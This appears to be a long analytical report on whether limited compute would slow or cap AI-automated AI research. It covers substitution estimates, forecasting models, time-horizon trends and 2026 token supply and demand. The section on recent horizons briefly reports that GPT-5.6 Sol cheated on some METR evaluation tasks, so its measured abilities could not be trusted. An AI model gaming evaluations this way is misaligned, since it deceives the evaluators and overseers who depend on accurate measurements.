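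The value of σ depends heavily on whether compute is measured as a raw quantity or in full-size experiments. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to researchers, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. But if the leading models also grew 100-fold, the company can run no more full-size experiments per researcher than before. Each experiment costs 10 times as much relative to a researcher's wage, yet the company has not replaced any of them with labour, so σ is 0 when measured in experiments.

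Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

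They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. However, the 0.89 estimate is below 1, so changing how prices are calculated is enough to turn raw compute and labour from substitutes into weak complements. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of roughly 300x.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used far more compute for experiments than for final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

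It also causes a problem for the estimate based on full-size experiments. Because research compute is always a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the equation, and only the number of employees remains to be explained. The result of roughly zero therefore means only that headcount hardly varied with the relative price of labour for a given amount of training compute, which is weak evidence about how research works.

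*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls the findings inconclusive.

### The argument that compute would stop an explosion

Epoch AI lacked reliable data from AI companies, so in 2025 it used evidence from the rest of the economy. It argued that labour and capital are usually complements, and cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, Epoch AI wrote, a software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

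Tom Davidson answered this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reconstructs it with the production function above. In this reconstruction, a σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which caps research at 5.7 times today's speed. Research would then slow down, because each new idea takes more work to find than the last. Other estimates of ρ from economics range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives caps between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

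Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would increase research labour by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That is slightly above the 5.7x ceiling, with no extra compute. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and even if manufacturing data don't apply to AI research, it could still depend on capital as much as manufacturing does. Whitfill and Wu's estimate for full-size experiments suggests that it depends on capital more.

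According to Davidson, researchers could also adapt to having too little compute. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies find production methods that suit the inputs they have. Companies take years to do this, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. In the extreme case, unlimited AI researchers could do an experiment's calculations in their heads, so a hard ceiling can't hold in principle. This isn't a practical way around a chip shortage, because AI researchers run on chips themselves, and one that worked through a neural network's calculations step by step would use far more compute than the experiment.

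The same problem arises in a milder form with ordinary research. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI output a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. On a fixed number of chips, every extra AI researcher leaves a little less compute for experiments, so L can't grow without reducing K, although the production function assumes it can.

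### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of the dispute is about how large researchers' experiments need to be. Eth and Davidson's earlier Forethought report, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. Research effort and the number of experiments then both grow during a software intelligence explosion, even though the number of chips does not.

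Whitfill and Wu argue that more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of full-size experiments a developer can run, because they improve the leading model and the experiment by the same factor. A developer with enough compute for ten experiments at the scale of its leading model before the improvement still has enough for ten afterwards. Extra experiments are useful only if researchers can learn what they need from runs that are ever smaller compared with the leading model.

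Davidson thinks more research effort could replace scarce compute. He cites the previous ten years, when the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, leaving room for fewer and fewer experiments at close to full size. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed down, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the measured progress came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Larger training runs could have kept the measured rate high even while researchers found fewer good ideas. Henry Josephson, who led research on this question at the University of Chicago, is more pessimistic about small experiments. He concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that improve large models most also take the most compute to find and validate.

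Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability C depends on the quality of algorithms, A, and training compute, T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing. AI researchers could then discover excellent algorithms that no developer had enough chips to use. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that this may be too pessimistic, because companies that expected to have more compute every year had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would look for other methods and might find them.

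Scarce compute may also limit some kinds of research more than others. Davidson argues that AI companies need only one way to improve AI without large experiments, such as better data or better software around an existing model. The production function, by contrast, represents research as a single process that slows when either input is short.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. This rests largely on the judgement that a maximum speed-up below 10x is implausible, and one below 30x somewhat implausible, because abundant AI researchers could design better experiments and stop bad ones early. Davidson therefore chooses ρ to fit a view about the maximum speed-up, rather than calculating the maximum from a measured ρ. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

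Davidson also argues that for values of ρ in that range, compute would make little difference early on, though that depends on what counts as little. With 1,000 times today's research labour, progress would be 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. Both are large accelerations, but ten years of progress would take about four months in the first case and a year in the second.

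### Whether progress would keep accelerating

Even with no ceiling, an explosion needs high enough returns to research. Ho and Whitfill define these returns, r, as the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of improvement boosts research enough to make the next round faster, and slows down if r is below 1.

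When they measured research input by the number of published papers, their central estimates of r were above 1, though the ranges were wide. Papers are a poor measure of research, so they also tried the compute and staff of leading companies. In natural logarithms, efficiency grew by about 1.1 per year (3x), OpenAI's spending on compute by 1.3 and its staff by 0.85. Weighting compute at two-thirds gives:

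r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

During a software explosion, only the labour input would grow. In the Cobb–Douglas case, that cuts the returns to research effort (r) to a third, or about 0.3. The conclusion would hold even if algorithmic efficiency had grown 10x per year, because r would then be 2.0, and a third of that is about 0.7.

These figures may be too low. AI companies also use ideas from universities, where research input has probably grown more slowly, and including that input would raise r. The calculation also treats better AI researchers as if they were just more researchers. Ho and Whitfill consider the existing data and models too weak to settle the question.

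Tadepalli gets a more favourable result from a model that divides research into many tasks. In this model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough and to become cheap enough to supply ever more labour for the tasks it can do. The returns to both the spread of automation and efficiency must exceed 1, and Tadepalli estimates them at 3.45 and 1.07 respectively. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in all the inputs.

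In this model, though, compute is used only to run AI researchers. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the 49% is the chance of an explosion if neither limits progress. Including either limit could only lower that chance.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in AI would have to help research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that r is 1, and find that the score rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point must then raise research productivity by a fraction *p*, where:

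1 × 6.5 × *p* > 1, so *p* > 0.15

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Anthropic's engineers recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, whereas studies from early 2025 found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The figure also describes engineers' labour, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in labour speeds up research 1.6x, or about 3% per point. The survey at OpenAI suggests an even smaller effect. If researchers would give up 30% of their compute to keep their agents, and compute has a weight of 0.59, the agents raise a team's output by only about 23% (1 ÷ 0.7^0.59 = 1.23).

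But the benefit per point is probably growing. If engineers' entire gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, the recent gain would be about 17% per point before adjusting for the weight of labour.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

Adding researchers or chips may not speed up work that has to happen step by step. Standard growth models ignore this limit, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI. In those models, progress can be arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. But no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try changes, see what happens and try again.

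AI research has similar sequences. Suppose an improvement takes ten rounds of experiments, each lasting a week and depending on the results of the one before. It will take ten weeks whether a company has a hundred AI researchers or a million. More chips would let the company test more ideas at once, but only faster chips or better methods could shorten each round.

Coordination is the other difficulty, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and combine their results. Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy starts with the same knowledge and can read every experiment log without training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

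Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research and combining the results. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount these tools can handle. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, an explosion happens as in the standard models. If they improve more slowly, but faster than the technology under study, the explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

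This weakens Davidson's argument that AI researchers could quickly reorganise their work around scarce compute, because finding a better way to organise research may itself take several rounds of trial and error. But nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves, and Trammell does not claim that it will prevent an explosion.

### How well AI did research in 2026

The forecasts assume AI systems that can do the work of good researchers. In 2026, AI systems could do a growing share of that work. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents at OpenAI completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of tasks that involved launching them.

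Whole research projects remained much harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new post-training method. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments.

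GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a more generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35%, but its method also made training much slower, and the model seems to have copied existing techniques. When stuck, both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably knew the paper from their training data but still failed to match its result, so the idea was difficult to carry out even for models that didn't have to invent it.

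Agents also failed at more open-ended questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and separate credits for GPUs. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they kept pursuing ideas that weren't working, and each spent less than half of the $3,000.

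In these tests, the agents' judgement was a more obvious problem than a lack of compute. Good judgement would let research labour replace experiments, because a researcher who can tell which idea deserves a week of compute, and when to abandon it, needs fewer runs to make the same discovery. Agents that repeat a failed run in the hope of a lucky score need more runs, so this evidence suggests that adding more agents of the 2026 kind would be a poor substitute for adding chips.

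The tests don't show whether compute would limit better AI researchers. Epoch AI gave both models the same budget, so the results don't show how much more they would have achieved with ten times as many GPU-hours. Its task also needed only small experiments. If the GPUs were H100s, a tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run about 1,400 such attempts a day. A leading company has plenty of compute for methods that researchers can test at this scale, and good ideas are scarcer. It could still lack the compute to test changes whose benefits appear only in very large runs.

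AI has done better where a computer can check each result quickly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an AI system that produced GPU code for a biology model that ran over 15% faster than the best human version. The AI used a strategy similar to that of the best human programmers but carried it out better. The paper contrasts such work with deeper contributions like Muon, a human-developed optimiser that cut the training time of a small language model by 21%.

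The evidence could soon be out of date. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

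Better experiments could separate the effect of compute from that of skill. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers compute budgets of random size and comparing what they discover. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues would vary both labour and compute at random, perhaps using AI agents in place of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. OpenAI's survey is similar, but it shows only how much researchers value each input today, not how quickly the benefit of extra staff would shrink if compute stopped growing.

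## What a compute slowdown would do to AI progress

Effective compute has been growing about 15x per year, with 5x coming from larger training runs and 3x from better algorithms. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. If their growth fell to 2.25x per year, Dean's forecast for the world's chip stock, and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow:

2.25 × 3 = 6.75x per year

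A developer would then need 3.6 years instead of 2.6 to reach 1,000 times today's effective compute.

The real loss could be larger, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need compute. Compute that grows 2.25x per year doubles about half as often as compute that grows 5x. If algorithmic efficiency also doubled half as often, its growth would fall from 3x to 1.7x per year. Effective compute would then grow only 3.9x per year, and the same 1,000-fold gain would take five years.

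Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect a slowdown. Investors unsure of their returns will add compute in steps, checking the results before they spend more, and larger projects take longer to build.

### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated how a compute slowdown would affect the abilities of AI agents. They measure ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because it succeeds that often only on easier tasks. METR, which developed the measure for software tasks, found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3x per year.

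The model of Whitfill and colleagues has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A algorithmic efficiency, C training compute and E experiment compute. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute. The second gives the speed of algorithmic progress, where λ says how much extra experiments help and β how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

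growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

If algorithms improve too fast for the available experiments, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. Efficiency therefore settles at a steady rate:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so twice the rate means twice as many doublings per year. If a developer also divides its research and development compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E grow at the same rate as the total, and:

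growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research and development compute

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. Since both the horizon and OpenAI's research and development compute grew at roughly steady rates until 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each with models of different sizes built using nearly the same methods. Within a family, the horizon rose with training compute along a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how each developer balanced model size and data. The estimated γ is 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

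With this value of γ, the rates from the start of the section give:

| Training compute per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Time horizon per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 3.4x | 7 months |
| 2.25x | 3x | 6.75x | 2.4x | 10 months |
| 2.25x | 1.7x | 3.9x | 1.9x | 13 months |

The first row is close to the measured 3.3x. However, the test with Llama and Qwen supports only half of the argument, because it measures how the horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same. It doesn't test whether researchers make fewer discoveries when experiment compute grows more slowly. The historical trend can't show whether this happens either, because AI companies' staff and spending grew along with their compute.

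### A delay of up to seven years

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's plans for compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. On these plans, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

If compute growth slowed, the length of task that AI can complete with 50% reliability would reach one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. The delay would be only two years for one-week tasks at 50% reliability, but seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability.

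Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that the old trend would have reached at the start of 2029 is reached a year late, at the start of 2030. One due at the start of 2034 is reached six years late, at the start of 2040.

Whitfill and colleagues also relaxed some of their assumptions. When they added human researchers to the second equation, the result hardly changed. If compute growth halves while staff keeps growing 1.6x per year, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

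Diminishing returns would affect the forecast much more. The largest models in the test did slightly worse than a straight line predicts, which may mean that γ falls as compute grows. A curve that allows for this fits the data a little better and lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. But the evidence for the curve comes from only two model families. If returns increased instead, the delays would be shorter than in the main forecast.

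The model's most important assumption is that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present the model as valid only until AI researchers can speed up progress without more compute.

### What the latest horizons suggest

Horizons have grown faster than the forecast's trend. A seven-month doubling time that reaches a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) during 2029 implies a horizon of two to five hours in February 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%.

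The online analysis *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in time horizons at about 10x per year, compared with about 3x before 2024. Compute growth didn't speed up nearly as much. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4x per year in 2024 and 2025. If horizons had kept growing at almost the same rate as compute, as they did in Whitfill and colleagues' data, they would also have grown about 4x per year.

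The most likely explanation is that companies began spending much more compute on reinforcement learning in 2024. Shifting compute this way can produce fast gains for a while without faster growth in total compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable part of compute spending. If it does, the proportional rule could still hold in the long run.

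Even so, the projected delays would shrink, because models would reach more milestones before the slowdown. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the 50% horizon would grow from 14.5 hours to one month by early 2027. The 80% horizon would reach one month in spring 2028, about when OpenAI's planned growth starts to slow. If the 80% horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would reach one month in 2030.

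METR can no longer measure the best models well enough to tell which of these is happening. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June 2026. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so an estimate of several weeks would be almost entirely extrapolation.

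### How research escapes the hardware limit in AI 2027

*AI 2027* combines hardware growth of 2.25x per year with a rapid acceleration in AI research. For each quarter of 2027, Dean gives a multiplier for the speed of AI research compared with its speed without AI help. The multiplier rises from 4x to 10x, 50x and finally 2,000x. At 50x, three months bring as much progress as human researchers would make alone in twelve and a half years.

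Over the same year the leading company's compute only doubles, but the company uses it very differently:

| | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute in use (H100e) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
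| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Speed of research | – | – | 4x | 2,000x |

Experiment compute grows from about 1 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027 to 5.3 million in the fourth, a 5.4-fold increase. The number of AI researchers doubles from 300,000 to 600,000 and each works almost twice as fast, so together they produce 3.7 times as much text per second. Both increases are far smaller than the 500-fold rise in the speed of research.

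More than nine-tenths of that rise, measured as a share of the final speed, therefore has to come from better use of each experiment. The AI researchers must choose far better experiments, learn much more from each one, or get the same information from much smaller runs. This assumption lets algorithms improve faster than the hardware limit would otherwise allow. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that algorithmic progress depends only on the amount of experiment compute. The truth is probably between the two, and depends on how well research effort can replace compute.

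Moving compute into experiments also helps, but real companies may have less room to do so. Dean assumed that experiments used 4% of the leading company's compute in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI suggest a much larger share that year, though the categories don't match exactly because Dean counts some unreleased models as training runs. If experiments already use a large share of a company's compute, the company can't multiply that share by nine.

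The timelines model behind the scenario predicted when AI would become a superhuman coder. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it treated labour as the only input to software progress, so a shortage of compute for experiments could not slow that progress in the model. It also ignored diminishing returns, so AI systems that doubled research productivity would have permanently doubled the rate of progress.

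### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which corrected both points. The new model first predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It extends METR's horizon trend as a function of effective compute, then estimates when a company will have enough to reach the required horizon.

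After that, progress depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. Extra coding ability helps less and less at this stage because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

The AI Futures Project also assumes that compute and staff will grow more slowly the further it looks ahead. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one:

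| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it can do all coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |
| Other changes, mostly to the horizon trend | 1 year |

In the AI Futures Model, slower growth in compute and staff causes a delay of one year, while Whitfill and colleagues projected a delay of four to seven years for a one-month horizon. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the one year is the change from an older forecast, not from the historical trend. In the AI Futures Model, AI also speeds up research before coding is fully automated, which makes up for some of the missing compute.

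Compute can still matter after AI takes over research. With Lifland's median settings, if only research taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. If the first took six months, the fifth would take just over a year, and faster progress would need more compute. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling is faster than the last. In 17%, each takes at most 70% as long as the one before, as in *AI 2027*. If the first doubling then took six months, the whole infinite series would finish within 20 months, unless AI reached some limit of intelligence first.

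Lifland thinks the model may overestimate the effect of scarce compute at this stage. Companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. AI could also speed up chip design and production, an effect the model leaves out.

### How the dates moved in 2026

The project's median dates for the Automated Coder became earlier with each update:

| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
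|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change mainly by faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Better news about chips was not the reason. In August the AI Futures Project was still using its compute projections from December, although Halstead had come to expect more spending on AI.

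The model's dates depend much more on the shape of the horizon trend than on compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises one of the model's 33 parameters, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) addresses this weakness by adding two other ways to date the milestone. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other uses AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, though the same people chose the settings for each. The August version also simulates the training run that turns better algorithms into a better model. Because training takes time and compute, this change lowered the forecast probability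 of very fast takeoffs.

By November the project expected research to be automated much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration, which on a logarithmic scale is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7x. Under the August model, the chance of such a speed-up by that month was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

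This revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3x and 3x. At 1.3x, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x, roughly what OpenAI's survey implies for its own research teams.

If the November forecast is right, AI will take over research before the slowdown that OpenAI's plans implied for 2028. Slower growth in compute would then mainly affect how fast AI improves afterwards. If automation takes until the 2030s, as Lifland expected a year earlier, much of the work needed to reach it will happen while compute is growing more slowly, which makes delays of several years more plausible.

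## Whether scarce hardware holds back other industries

During the hardware shortage of 2026, companies that use AI ran into usage limits, and makers of phones, computers and cars had to compete with AI data centres for memory. Cheap phones were affected most, and the market research firm IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall by two-thirds between 2025 and 2027. Robotics and laboratory science use AI too, but they also need gears, factories and physical tests, which may run short before chips do.

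### How much text the world's chips can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how many tokens, or pieces of text, the world's chips could produce per second. It assumed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model at the time. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute.

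A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens at once and stores intermediate results for each. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips have to load the whole model from memory, along with the stored results.

For each stage, Epoch AI compares the time for the arithmetic with the time for moving data, and takes the longer of the two. Suppose a rack of 72 GB200 chips serves *B* users at once, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The times in milliseconds are:

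| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | *B* | 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* |
| Decoding | 0.5 × *B* | 868 + 0.5 × *B* |

The model takes up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so loading the model once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Prefill requires loading the model once, while decoding requires loading it 1,000 times, so arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decoding.

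Providers can overlap the two stages. While the arithmetic units wait for memory during decoding, they start on the next requests. The time for a whole batch is then the larger of the two column totals:

time = max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*) milliseconds

With 100 users, a batch takes 919 milliseconds and the rack produces 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users, a batch takes 1.3 seconds, but the rack produces 667,000 tokens per second because more users share the time it takes to load the model. Adding more users doesn't raise output further, because the rack is already doing arithmetic as fast as it can.

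Real systems are slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. With these corrections, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second, so the 27,000 GB200 racks could produce 11 billion tokens per second. The GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion.

Longer inputs reduce output sharply, because a model relates each token to all the earlier ones:

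| Input tokens per request | Typical use | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Average request from a coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long session with an agent | 500 million |

An input 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40. The leading closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so they would produce fewer tokens on the same chips. Developers also need many of these chips for research. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out 60% of the world's AI compute.

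Epoch AI expects the arithmetic capacity of installed hardware to grow 3.4x per year. Memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1x per year, so arithmetic capacity becomes the limit over time.

### When demand could overtake supply

Nobody measures the demand for tokens at a fixed price and model size, so Epoch AI uses several proxies. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year.

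Most of the world's 5 billion tokens are probably input tokens. With eight input tokens for each output token, about 0.6 billion would be output tokens, a small fraction of the 20 billion that the chips could produce. Even if every request had 128,000 input tokens, the same traffic would include only about 40 million output tokens per second, and the chips could still produce 500 million.

Coding agents could use far more. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, including the input that goes with them. Meta's 85,000 employees used about 1 million output tokens each per day. The world has roughly 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If those 14 million engineers used it as heavily as people at Meta or Apple,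 they would need between:

14 million × 1 million ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 160 million tokens per second

14 million × 25 million ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 4 billion tokens per second

The chips could produce the upper figure with short or medium inputs, but not with the longest ones, so a shortage would probably affect long agent sessions first.

The highest estimate of supply, 20 billion, is five times the highest estimate of demand. If supply grows 3.4x per year and demand 10x, demand catches up after *t* years, when:

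5 × 3.4^*t* = 10^*t*

*t* = ln 5 ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) = 1.49

Demand would catch up with capacity in about 18 months, or in 14 months if capacity grew only 2.5x per year, as chip sales have since 2024. The difference is only four months because demand grows much faster than capacity in either case.

Efficiency gains, which let the same chips serve more requests, could make a much larger difference. For open models, better algorithms save perhaps 3x per year. Treating such savings as extra supply gives:

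| Supply at the start, relative to demand | No efficiency gain | 1.5x per year | 2x per year | 3x per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 8 months | 12 months | 22 months | never |
| 5x | 18 months | 29 months | 50 months | never |
| 20x | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months | never |

At 3x, effective supply grows 10.2x per year, slightly faster than demand. However, cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile, and users of agents keep sending longer inputs. Epoch AI concluded in May that a shortage was probably near, but stressed how uncertain its demand figures were.

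### Who went without AI in 2026

Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour limits within 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowance faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, such as OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while its coding assistant, Codex, grew to four million developers a week.

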